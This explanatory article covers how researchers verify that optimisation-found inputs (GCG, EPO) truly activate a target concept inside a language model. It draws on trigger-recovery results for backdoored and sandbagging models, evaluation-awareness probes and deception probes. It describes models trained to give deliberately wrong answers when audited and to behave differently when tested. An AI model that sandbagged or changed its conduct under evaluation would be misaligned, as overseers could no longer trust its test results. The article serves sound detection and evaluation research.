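# Checking that inputs found by search activate the intended internal representation

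## How a searched-for input can produce the right output for the wrong reason

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Researchers who test these models for safety want to know which inputs lead to bad behaviour, such as a lie or a deliberately wrong answer. They can't try every input by hand, so they use a search program. It starts from some text, changes it a little at a time and keeps the changes that raise a chosen score, such as the probability of a particular wrong answer. The final text is called an optimised input.

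A high score shows that the input produces the output, but not how. The model may have answered wrongly because the input activated what the researcher was studying, such as a trained disposition to underperform during an audit, or merely because the input was confusing. These explanations support very different conclusions about the model, and telling them apart requires examining what happens between input and output.

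### Layers, activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists. An activation is the list at a given layer and position for a given input. In Pythia-12B, an open model with twelve billion parameters, each activation contains 5,120 numbers. After the last layer, the network computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

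An activation of 5,120 numbers is a point in a 5,120-dimensional space. Much research on the internals of networks assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and that the concept is more strongly present the further an activation extends along that direction. The reading is the dot product of the activation *x* and the direction *v*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats this linear representation hypothesis as an approximation that works well in some settings rather than as a general law.

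Two tools rely on this idea. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on activations from labelled examples to detect a concept in new ones. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes a probe as a test of what information the activations contain, but a model can carry information that it does not use. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each learned direction, together with its strength on an input, is called a latent. Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the texts on which it is strongest.

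### Searching over inputs

A search over images can change every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the score. This doesn't work for text because there are no intermediate values between tokens. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as an attack on safety-trained models, therefore uses gradients only to suggest which tokens to try. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes the procedure as follows.

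1. Write the prompt as a table with one row per position and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row holds a single 1, in the column of the token that stands there, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this table by the model's embedding matrix gives the same vectors as looking the tokens up, and the multiplication, unlike the look-up, has a gradient.
2. Run the model, compute the score, and run a backward pass. Every cell of the table now holds an estimate of how the score would change if that token stood at that position.
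3. Shortlist the *k* most promising tokens and build a batch of candidate prompts, each of which differs from the current prompt in one randomly chosen position.
4. Run the model on every candidate, measure the actual score, keep the best candidate, and go back to step 2.

The fourth step is needed because a gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, and swapping a whole token is a large one.

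Prompts that come out of GCG are usually gibberish, since readable text makes up a tiny part of all possible token sequences and nothing in the procedure favours it. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a term for fluency and called the result Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO). It maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1}\big)$$

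where *t* is a prompt of *n* tokens, *f* is the score that the searcher cares about, and *m* is a language model's prediction of the next token from those before it. *H* is the cross-entropy, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. The sum divided by *n* is therefore the average surprise of the text, and λ sets how heavily surprising text counts against a prompt.

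The right λ varies from target to target and isn't known beforehand, so EPO keeps a population of *M* prompts, one for each of *M* values of λ. In every round, each prompt produces *r* children by single-token swaps, and the algorithm picks the best of all *Mr* children for each λ. Because searches of this kind easily get stuck, it periodically discards all but one prompt and rebuilds the population. The search produces a range of prompts, from natural ones with modest scores to garbled ones with high scores. GCG is the special case with one prompt and λ set to zero. On Pythia-12B, Thompson and colleagues used eight prompts, 32 children per prompt and 300 rounds, or nearly 77,000 candidate texts for a single target.

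In the formula, *f* can measure an output, such as the logit of a chosen token minus the logit of its strongest competitor, or something inside the network, such as how strongly one neuron activates or the dot product of an activation with a chosen direction. Thompson and colleagues observe that this choice is the main difference between adversarial attacks on language models and visualising what a network's components respond to.

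When a search targets an output, every internal route that produces the right token counts equally. In the EPO experiments, even with single-word targets, the search often just repeated the target word in the prompt, so Thompson and colleagues had to reject any prompt that contained it. Targeting a neuron or direction inside the model fixes one point on the route, but the searcher then relies on its label being accurate. One neuron in Pythia-12B responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and the search strongly activated it with combinations like "ie example, if". Many prompts that had nothing to do with examples also activated it, though more weakly.

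### The two meanings of "rash"

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for searches of this kind, and one of its tasks shows the problem. Each item is a short story leading up to a final word, and the search may rewrite one sentence of it. The score is the logit of a target word minus the logit of the word that the original story makes natural. In one story, a man tries a new mountain trail and arrives at the summit either "triumphant" or "injured". To make "injured" more likely, the search method EPO rewrote the middle sentence so that he checked the weather but chose unsuitable gear. This is the kind of change the benchmark is meant to elicit, because the new sentence gives a reason for the new ending.

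In another story, economic experts find a young politician's healthcare plan either "sound" or "rash", with "rash" as the target. The designers meant "rash" in the sense of hasty. EPO's replacement sentence was "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles causes a skin rash, so the sentence probably raised the probability of the word in its medical sense. The logit difference still moved the right way, and a table of scores would list this input as a success alongside the one about the hiker. The medical explanation is a good guess, but it comes from reading the text rather than from the model's activations.

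Graham and colleagues also describe a search that appended "however" to a sentence about new locks and an alarm system, which changed the probable ending from "secure" to "vulnerable". To see how common such shortcuts are, they checked a random sample of 20 stories by hand. EPO had inserted the target word in eight, exploited a second meaning in one, and reversed the sense with a conjunction in one. Twenty stories are too few to estimate precise rates. Inserting the target word, the most common shortcut, is also the easiest to block, since a filter can exclude that word. Filtering out second meanings is harder because it requires determining which meaning the model was using.

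Requiring inputs to be fluent helps only partly, because fluency is weak evidence of which part of the network a text activates. The benchmark keeps outputs whose average cross-entropy is between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human text, and human ratings of fluency agreed closely with this measure. The filter removes much of the gibberish, but a sentence that ends in "however" still reads well enough, and a real trigger can be an unreadable string.

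### Behaviour without the trigger

Unlike the story task, a search for the trigger of a backdoored model has a single correct answer. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a certain cue, the trigger. The person who trained the model knows the trigger, so they can compare it with what the search finds.

Graham and colleagues assembled ten such models. They made some of them by fine-tuning Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, on multiple-choice science questions, each preceded by a system log. Half of the logs contained a trigger, and in those examples a wrong answer replaced the right one. The resulting models sandbag, meaning they give wrong answers on purpose. Their accuracy could exceed 80% without the trigger and fell sharply with it. Another model, which Price and colleagues trained from Llama 2 in 2024, outputs a fixed hostile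 phrase when given news headlines from 2023.

The search did not have access to any of this. It scored each input by the logit of the bad output, which was a wrong answer for the sandbagging models and the hostile phrase for the headline model. Graham and colleagues then checked 50 randomly drawn results per method to see whether the search had found the trigger.

| Trigger | Behaviour | Recovery by EPO | Recovery by GCG |
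|---|---|---|---|
| One-token password ("flower") | Wrong answers | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | Wrong answers | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | Wrong answers | 0% | 0% |
| System log indicating an audit | Wrong answers | 0% | 0% |
| News headlines from 2023 | Fixed hostile phrase | 1.1 out of 10 | 0.0 out of 10 |

With samples of fifty, the gap between 5.1% and 2.5% is about one result, which is too small to rank the two methods, but both mostly failed. The last two rows depend on judgements by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. For the audit trigger, GPT-4o was asked to find the odd one out among three genuine triggers and one search result, and it picked the search result every time. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that this test may be too strict. For the headlines, GPT-4o rated how closely each result resembled a *New York Times* headline from after July 2023. The average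 was 1.1, even though it had been told to be generous.

Other models, from a 2024 competition that Rando and colleagues ran, comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a password. On these models, the search failed for every password that was several tokens long.

One reason for the failure is that the search follows small improvements in the score. A three-token password has no effect until all three tokens are in place, so no single swap towards it improves the score, and the gradient doesn't point towards it either. Confusing the model, by contrast, raises the score gradually, so the search tends to move in that direction and away from the password.

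Prefixes from both methods still lowered the accuracy of the password models, though less strongly and less consistently than the real passwords did. Some inserted a second question before the original one, so the model's answer no longer fitted. Others switched the model to a different task, such as reciting the alphabet. Neither kind of prefix required the model to have a backdoor. An input like this, which produces the target output without engaging the concept the searcher was looking for, is a bypass.

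Other results are harder to classify. One was an unfinished sentence about the strength of Japanese women, which produced wrong answers despite having no visible connection to the password or the question. It may be a bypass, or it may be an alternative trigger, an input that looks nothing like the genuine trigger but activates the same internal mechanism. Some of the texts that worked on the headline model are more suggestive of an alternative trigger, because they mentioned Omicron, a COVID variant not named in the model's fine-tuning data. If the model had learned something like "this text comes from after a certain date", a headline about Omicron could activate that concept as legitimately as the headlines it was trained on. The output score is equally good whether the input is a bypass or an alternative trigger.

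Graham and colleagues recognise this difficulty and inspected outputs manually to separate shortcuts that reveal something about the model from uninformative artefacts. This works for the alphabet, but it cannot settle the sentence about Japanese women, because the question is about the model and a reader has only the text. An internal check would fill that gap. The benchmark contains a hint that internal signals are useful, since a search aimed at a probe for the audit trigger came much closer to that trigger than the search aimed at wrong answers.

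### The same gap in other searches for triggers

The ContextBench models are few and small, but an earlier competition had the same outcome. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, participants received backdoored Pythia models along with the harmful strings they could produce, and had to reconstruct the triggers. The organisers scored entries by how often a submitted trigger produced the string and by recall, a measure of textual overlap with the true triggers. In *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) found good recall much harder to achieve than a high success rate, and stressed how difficult it is to tell intended triggers from unintended ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the best recall at about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random guessing, which scores above zero because short phrases overlap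 by accident. It also suggests that the gap between success rate and recall widens as models grow, but this is so far a conjecture.

The problem also arises with image classifiers, where the search looks for a pattern of pixels that makes the network assign a chosen label. *DISTIL* (2025), which introduces one such search method, says that existing methods cannot guarantee that the pattern is more than a perturbation that flips the output. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which sums up a US research programme on backdoored networks, such methods assume a small, consistent trigger and struggle when several triggers lead to one label. They were still often good at detecting whether a network had a backdoor, and in some rounds they separated backdoored from clean models almost perfectly. But a pattern can be evidence of a backdoor without being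 the trigger, so successful detection does not show that the search found what the backdoor responds to.

The same problem can arise when optimising inside the network. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Qin and colleagues optimised these vectors until the model gave a known response, then compared them with the latents of a sparse autoencoder to identify the trigger. This worked on three toy backdoors. For a model that refused requests related to fruit, for example, the leading latents concerned fruit. They then tested a model fine-tuned on invented documents claiming that people with a peanut allergy must avoid bananas. The method found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none of their leading latents related to peanuts. The paper leaves open whether the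 methods were too weak or realistic mechanisms are harder to recover. In either case, the score depended only on the response, and the optimisation produced that response with vectors that Qin and colleagues could not connect with the trigger.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes reliable signals inside a backdoored model when its trigger is present in the input, so a check has at least something to look for.

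### Bad contexts that are not jailbreaks

*Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, January 2025) states the problem that motivates these searches in ordinary models, which have no planted backdoor. Suppose a model behaves well in context A but would write a security hole into a program or tell a lie in a related context B. The aim is to find a method that produces B from A before B occurs in use. Success seems easy to confirm by running the model on the proposed context and looking at the output.

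Irving, Bloom and Korbak add a reservation that undermines this test. If a model is open to jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to break through its safety training, then some context may make it produce bad output even when it is "not misbehaving" in some sense. Such a context is weak evidence of what the model is disposed to do. They think there is a sensible notion of bad contexts that are not jailbreaks, but admit that defining it is subtle.

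The comments under the post discuss whether outputs alone could supply the definition. One commenter agreed with the worry, arguing that with enough optimisation, a language model can be made to say whatever the searcher wants. By the estimate this commenter cited, controlling the embedding at one position is enough to dictate about 124 tokens of output half of the time. Swapping tokens gives the searcher less control, but still enough to make "no context leads to bad output" a hopeless standard. The commenter proposed looking instead at whether a model that enters a region of contexts where its responses are bad keeps generating its way into more such regions without drifting back.

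The reply was that this definition still considers only outputs. A strong jailbreak could push a well-intentioned model into a run of bad behaviour that looks the same from outside. The reply therefore proposed adding a condition on inputs, something like the model being unlikely to behave this way when nobody is attacking it. The objection seems right, and it applies to any definition that mentions only outputs, however long the stretch of output it considers.

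Another participant suggested restricting the search to plausible text, as judged by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. EPO's fluency term already does this, with the limits that the story task exposed. A different comment proposed a stricter requirement, that the search look for scenarios that the model finds believable, that lead it to reason as it would in a real case, both internally and in its words, and that result in bad behaviour. A reply held that this would mostly require access to the model's internals. The UK AI Security Institute has since listed eliciting bad contexts as an open problem in its *Interpretability* research agenda, where it asks whether a search could keep the content of a test question while lowering the model's awareness that it is a test. It would be hard to tell from the model's answer whether such a search had succeeded,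 since a model can give the same answer whether or not it registers the test.

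## Stating what is to be shown and preparing comparison inputs

The claim that an input "activates the concept of being audited" can mean three things. Presence means that the activations contain a readable representation of the concept. Use means that the output depends on that representation. Shared route means that the representation arises and acts as it does for genuine triggers, which are inputs that the researcher knows on independent grounds to engage the concept. Each claim needs its own test, and a researcher who tests only presence can easily report the other two without evidence.

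### Presence, use and shared route

A probe or a sparse-autoencoder latent tests presence. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example, small enough to check by hand, of presence without use. The network takes three whole numbers *i*, *j* and *k*, and its three hidden units compute *i + j*, *i + j + k* and *k*. The output is a weighted sum of the three:

$$0\cdot(i+j)\;+\;1\cdot(i+j+k)\;+\;0\cdot k$$

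A probe on the first unit reads *i + j* without error, but changing that unit does not affect the output because its weight is zero.

The same thing happens in real language models. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models with a harmless backdoor in which three Latin-sounding words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French or German. They scored each latent by F1, which combines the share of triggered inputs that activate the latent with the share of its activations that occur on triggered inputs, and has a maximum of 1. One latent in the autoencoder for layer 15's attention component reached an F1 of 1.0 for the French trigger. Yet ablating the latents selected from that autoencoder did not reduce the switch to French at all, and adding a selected direction to prompts without the trigger produced French in only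 1% of cases.

Testing whether a model uses a representation therefore requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the information that a probe relies on and measures whether the model's predictions change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a complementary test, which takes only the part of the activation that the probe reads, copies it from one run into another, and checks whether the output shifts. If an optimised input makes a model sandbag, and removing the audit representation brings back the right answers, the wrong answers depended on that representation.

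A claim that two inputs share a route needs to be stated more carefully, because they may share only part of it. Antoun and colleagues summarise earlier work on how the French trigger operates in Gaperon. Early attention heads gather the trigger words into the last token position, the middle layers carry the signal forward, and the final layer converts it into French words. The trigger also takes over language machinery that the model already has. An ordinary request for a French translation presumably uses some of the same late machinery. An alternative trigger cannot share the earliest steps, since it consists of different words. Anyone claiming a shared route should therefore specify the layer from which the two routes coincide. The claim can then be tested by comparing activations from that layer onwards and checking that the same interventions have the same effects on both kinds of input.

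### Bypass or alternative trigger

An optimised input counts as a bypass or an alternative trigger depending on the mechanism it engages, and its resemblance to the genuine trigger is only a clue. Suppose a model sandbags after the password "flower" and a search finds that "blossom" has the same effect. If fine-tuning tied the wrong answers to a representation that both words share, "blossom" is an alternative trigger. But it is a bypass if it works by making a chemistry question look like one about gardening.

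Some evidence suggests that backdoors respond to inputs other than the trained trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words also drew harmful responses from backdoored versions of two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and concludes that the trigger is not unique. This result is consistent with alternative triggers being common. But the rate of harmful responses could be the same if some of those words worked as ordinary jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how many of them activated the backdoor.

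A nonsense string is harder to accept as an alternative trigger because no reader would see an audit in it, but it qualifies if it produces the internal state that genuine audit logs produce and the wrong answers depend on that state. A model can arguably represent an audit even when the text contains nothing of the kind. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed criteria for saying that a language model represents a property, including that the system uses the information and that its activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. By that standard, a false alarm is compatible with representing audits. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. Dropping the criterion doesn't make accuracy a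 requirement, so the string can count on either view. Even then, it shows only that the mechanism exists and some text can activate it, not whether any text that users actually write would do so.

A news story about a company's tax affairs may mention audits without the model taking itself to be audited. The model may still represent audits as a topic, and a carelessly built probe would respond to that. If the story produces wrong answers without activating "I am being audited", it is a bypass. Fine-tuning may also have taught the model to react to the word "audit" in a system log rather than to its own situation. Then even the genuine trigger would fail to activate "I am being audited", and the researcher would have to correct the description of the target concept. Logs that imply an audit without using the word, and texts about other people's audits that do use it, help to tell these possibilities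 apart.

An input can also instruct the model to answer wrongly. This is a bypass if the target concept is "I am being audited". But if the target is "I am deliberately giving a wrong answer", the instruction may fully activate the concept without revealing anything about a hidden disposition, so the searcher has to decide beforehand which concept is the target. The same problem arises with deception probes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that one family of probes detected that a model was operating under deceptive instructions, not whether it had carried out the deception. A positive reading from such a probe on an optimised input could mean only that the text resembles an instruction to deceive.

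Some inputs fit neither category. For example, a text might suggest an audit but also garble the question so badly that the model would get it wrong anyway. The researcher should then report that the concept is present but the output doesn't depend on it, instead of choosing one of the two labels.

### The comparison inputs

A reading on an optimised input means little without readings on other inputs for comparison, each chosen to rule out a particular mistake. The comparison sets for the audit trigger could look like this.

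| Set | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine triggers | Audit logs that played no part in building the probe | How often the probe detects the concept when it is there |
| Matched inputs without the concept | Maintenance logs of the same length and layout | Whether the probe responds to length, layout or vocabulary |
| Same output for an innocent reason | Instructions to answer wrongly, or questions that are too hard for the model | Whether the probe responds to the output |
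| Optimised controls | Texts that the same search produced for an unrelated target | Whether the probe responds to optimised text as such |

Work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, shows most clearly why matching matters. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe in the standard way, using benchmark questions as examples of evaluation and real user messages as examples of deployment. It labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the user messages as evaluation. She then had another model rewrite user requests in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions, while keeping what the user wanted. The probe labelled 94.5% of these as evaluation too. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding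 to layout rather than formality.

To fix this, Devbunova trained a second probe on all four combinations of evaluation or deployment with benchmark or casual format, so that format no longer predicted the label. Its error on the reformatted user requests was 7.2%. It also correctly labelled every prompt in a set of casual evaluations, all of which the first probe had missed.

Small flaws in a comparison set can hide this kind of problem. The model that did the rewriting sometimes filled in an answer, which real benchmark questions don't contain. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the first probe mislabelled only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites, which made it look better than it was. A probe could also have used length as a shortcut, because the typical benchmark question had 248 characters and the typical user message had 113, so she selected user messages that matched the questions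 in length.

The second probe's success is weaker evidence than the first probe's failure. Its casual evaluation prompts were opening turns from a dialogue dataset, while its casual deployment prompts came from a collection of chatbot conversations. The probe may have partly learned to tell these sources apart, and the test could not rule this out because its items came from the same sources. Devbunova acknowledges that some of her sets are proxies. She also studied only one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) indicates that format matters less as models grow, so the 94.5% result may not hold for larger models.

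That second paper uses a classification of the cues that appear in models' reasoning about being tested, including test-like formatting, artificial names, and items memorized from known benchmarks. Matched inputs for an evaluation concept should contain as many of these cues as possible. The remaining category, inference about the purpose of the prompt, is closer to what researchers usually mean by awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise uses rewritten prompts as controls, because benchmark conclusions can depend strongly on wording.

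Inputs that produce the same output for an innocent reason help catch a different mistake. In Gaperon, Antoun and colleagues compared triggered prompts with ordinary requests to translate into French or German, and with random samples of the training text. A latent that responds to both the trigger and the translation requests may stand for French, translation or instructions in general, rather than the trigger. For a sandbagging model, it is also worth running the search for wrong answers on a copy of the model that never received the backdoor. Any inputs found this way work without a trigger, so they are realistic examples of bypasses.

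Unlike Antoun and colleagues, who already knew the triggers, a researcher checking inputs found by search needs optimised controls, because optimised text can push a model's internal quantities far beyond their usual range. When Graham and colleagues used EPO to activate sparse-autoencoder latents, the activations from the fluent results averaged about three times the highest activation in the reference examples from a training corpus. A probe that works well on ordinary text may behave differently at such values. For comparable controls, the researcher should keep the search method, starting text, length, number of rounds and fluency weight the same, and change only the target, for instance to the probability of an arbitrary word. The researcher should also remove any controls that happen to mention audits.

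### Layer, position and threshold

Early layers largely reflect the words of the input, and the last layers reflect the model's upcoming output. The last layers are especially poor places to look for a bypass, because a bypass and an alternative trigger lead to the same output. In Gaperon's 8-billion-parameter model, for example, the best latent for the French trigger at layer 31, the last layer, caught 95% of the triggered cases, but only 19% of the cases it flagged were triggered. Ablating the selected latents at that layer did not suppress French, which rose from 71% to 77% of continuations. Antoun and colleagues interpret these latents as traces of a language choice that the model has already made. By contrast, ablating latents in the main stream of activations at layer 15 reduced French from 82% to 3%.

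The token position matters too. Antoun and colleagues could read the activations at the last word of the trigger because earlier work had shown that the signal passes through it. An optimised input has no such known point. The researcher can read the last token before the answer, as Devbunova did, or take the highest reading anywhere in the text. Taking the highest reading makes false positives more likely, so the researcher has to apply the same rule to comparison inputs of the same length. Choosing a different layer does not make up for poor comparison sets. Devbunova's first probe mislabelled between 94.3% and 94.6% of the reformatted requests at each of the five layers she reports, from layer 8 to layer 31.

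The researcher should use the comparison inputs to fix the layer, position and threshold before reading any candidate from the search. With ten layers and fifty tokens, each candidate has 500 readings, and one of them may well look impressive by chance. Statisticians call using the same data to choose a question and answer it "double dipping". *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the problem, traces warnings about it back to the 1940s and notes that testing only hypotheses specified in advance avoids it. The Gaperon results need some care for this reason. Antoun and colleagues mostly report the best scores from groups of training runs, and the best F1 and the best ablation result in a group can come from different autoencoders. These scores show what some autoencoder in the group can achieve, but not how well one chosen in advance would do, although the paper also describes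 several individual runs.

### What a false-positive rate does to a positive reading

The following numbers are constructed. Suppose that 20% of the inputs returned by a search engage the target concept, and that the probe detects 90% of those. If *f* is the probe's false-positive rate on the remaining inputs, the probability that an input with a positive reading engages the concept is

$$P(\text{concept}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{0.9\times 0.2}{0.9\times 0.2+f\times 0.8}$$

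The probe's false-positive rate on optimised controls is the relevant one, because the candidates are also optimised texts. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 search results engage the concept and the probe flags 180 of them. If the probe also fires on 30% of optimised controls, it would flag 240 of the other 800 results, and a positive reading would be right in 180 of 420 cases, or about 43%. Using the probe's 1% false-positive rate on natural text without the concept would give only 8 false positives, and a positive reading would appear to be right in 180 of 188 cases, or about 96%.

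The number of controls also limits what the researcher can conclude. If the 30% came from 15 false alarms on 50 controls, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 19% to 44%, and the probability after a positive reading would fall from about 54% to 34% across that range. Even with no false alarms on 50 controls, the true rate could be as high as 6%, which would put that probability at 79%. The detection rate is also uncertain, because the researcher measures it on genuine triggers and it may be lower for alternative triggers that look nothing like them.

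### Keeping the check separate from the search

If the search maximised a probe's reading, a high reading on that probe confirms only that the search worked. In the calculation above, the false-positive rate and the detection rate would both be close to 100%, so a positive reading would leave the probability at the initial 20%.

This is again double dipping, which *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) describes as a source of distorted statistics and invalid inference in brain research. *The random analyst* (2026) points out that even a fully prespecified selection rule picks whichever result the errors in the data happen to favour, and that evaluating on independent data keeps those errors out. Running the same text through the same neural network again gives essentially the same activations, so repeating the measurement doesn't provide independent data. The search exploited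 errors in the probe, so the evaluation has to use a different probe.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much a replacement can help in a related setting. They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them. For each task and model size they built 25, using five pretraining runs with different random seeds and five fine-tuning runs on each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. The researchers then used one reward model to pick the best of several answers and scored its choice with the others. The model that made the choice rated it highest. Models from the same pretraining run also overrated it, while those from other pretraining runs rated it significantly lower. Combining models from different pretraining runs helped, but did not remove errors that all of them shared. For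 example, assistants trained against such a combination still overused formulaic answer formats.

Checks on activations can't be as independent as this, because every probe has to read the same model. A different model can't show what the first one represents, so the most effective kind of variation in that experiment has no direct counterpart here. The checks can still be partly independent. Changing the random seed does little for a standard linear probe, because its training has a single best solution that almost any seed will reach. Using other training examples can do much more, provided that they don't share the same shortcuts. Devbunova's two probes, for example, read the same layer of the same model but classified most of the reformatted requests differently. Reading another layer, or using a sparse autoencoder instead of a probe, changes the method further. An intervention differs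 most, because it measures a change in the output.

The optimised controls show how independent two instruments are. If each fires on 30% of the controls and their errors are unrelated, both will fire on about 9%. With the constructed figures used earlier, two positive readings raise the probability to about 69% if the instruments' correct detections are also independent. If the two instruments always fire together, the second adds no information and the probability stays at 43%. The second instrument must also stay out of the search, because discarding every candidate it rejects and then searching again makes it part of the selection.

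In ContextBench, the search aimed at a probe came much closer to the audit trigger than the search for wrong answers did. Graham and colleagues trained linear probes to detect the trigger, using the data that had created the backdoor, and then used EPO to maximise the reading along a probe's direction. The resulting texts elicited sandbagging in nearly 100% of cases. Unlike a high probe reading, these wrong answers are real evidence, because the search's score no longer included the model's answers. They suggest that the probe was a far better search target than the output.

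The experiment doesn't show that the backdoor uses the direction that the probe reads. If the probe had learned only the vocabulary of audit logs, a search aimed at it would still produce text resembling audit logs, which would trigger the backdoor through whatever mechanism real logs do. Graham and colleagues report the experiment briefly, with no figure for how close the texts came to the trigger and no search towards an unrelated direction. Without that control, it is hard to say how many of the wrong answers arose simply because the text was strongly optimised, although nearly 100% would be high for confusion alone. A direct test would be to ablate the probe's direction while the model reads these texts, which should restore the right answers if the backdoor depends on that direction. Graham and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation in using the method to find unknown triggers,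 which is that training the probe took labelled examples of the trigger that someone looking for an unknown one wouldn't have.

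## Reading the concept with a probe

A probe tests for presence, the weakest of the three claims. Fitting one is easy once the genuine triggers and comparison inputs exist, but working out what its score responds to is harder. Deception probes are a good example because several groups have tested them on kinds of lies absent from the training data.

### Building and calibrating the probe

The procedure has four steps.

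1. Run the model on labelled examples with and without the concept, and save the activations at one layer.
2. Fit a direction that separates the two groups.
3. Run the probe on comparison inputs that lack the concept, and set a threshold that few of them exceed.
4. Score the candidate at the same layer, at positions fixed beforehand.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) collected their examples from about 200 true and false factual statements. They presented each statement as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The two instructions form an instruction pair, and the probe learns to classify which one the model received.

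There are two common ways to fit the direction. A logistic probe converts an activation *x* into a probability:

$$P(\text{concept}\mid x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training chooses the weights *w* and the offset *b* that minimise

$$-\sum_i\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if example *i* has the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and $p_i$ is the probability that the probe assigns to it. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples can usually separate its training data perfectly, whatever the labels are.

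A difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation. It subtracts the average activation of the examples without the concept from the average of those with it:

$$v=\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{y_i=1}x_i-\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{y_i=0}x_i$$

The score is then $v\cdot x$. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) scales $v$ to a standard length so that scores from different layers are comparable. A logistic probe can give less weight to directions in which both groups vary widely. A difference-of-means probe doesn't adjust for that variation, but it is less able to overfit a small training set.

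Both kinds of score need calibrating before they are used on a candidate. The logistic probability is accurate only for inputs that resemble the training data and have the same share of positives, so the researcher needs the comparison inputs to set a threshold. If only 100 of them are available, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate depends on a single input. Several hundred are safer, and they should include optimised controls. Natarajan and colleagues also subtract the median score on a set of ordinary instructions, so that a score of zero is typical of unrelated text.

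Most studies report a probe's performance as AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the examples the wrong way round. AUROC measures only the ranking within one test set, so a probe can rank a new kind of text perfectly even if all its scores there lie above the threshold set on earlier text.

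### Reading the response instead of the inserted text

A probe that reads activations over the words of an optimised input may respond to just one of the words the search chose. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured this in probes for malicious requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test data from the same sources as their training data, but they also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process.

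Wang and colleagues then had a language model replace the harmful content of malicious requests while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests as malicious. When the language model also rephrased the requests, the probes correctly classified between 83% and 100% of them as harmless in the two datasets tested, so they had been relying heavily on phrasing. These probes read the last token of the prompt, where the network can draw on everything before it, so moving a probe from the suspicious word to the end of the inserted text is not enough to prevent this reliance.

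Applying the probe to the model's response helps because its words can be held constant. The researcher appends the same answer to the candidate and to every comparison input, then averages the probe's score over the answer's tokens. Since the words are identical, any difference in score must come from what the network carried over from the earlier text. Natarajan and colleagues use the same principle in their training pairs. They also leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe reads "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false.

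A probe on the response can still pick up the topic or wording of the prompt, because the network carries that information forward. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* describes probes that read the last token of the response and detected instructions to deceive rather than lies. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had answered correctly despite an instruction to lie. The probes separated both these examples and real lies from honest examples with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

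An answer supplied by the researcher may also put the model in an unusual state, because the model might never have given that answer. Anthropic describes a related hypothesis, that lie detectors generalise poorly because they learn from lies the model did not produce itself. It therefore makes sense to score the model's own response as well as the fixed one. If the response is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test, the natural place to apply the probe is the position just before that letter, since the choice of letter depends on the activation there.

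### Matching the probe to the kind of deception

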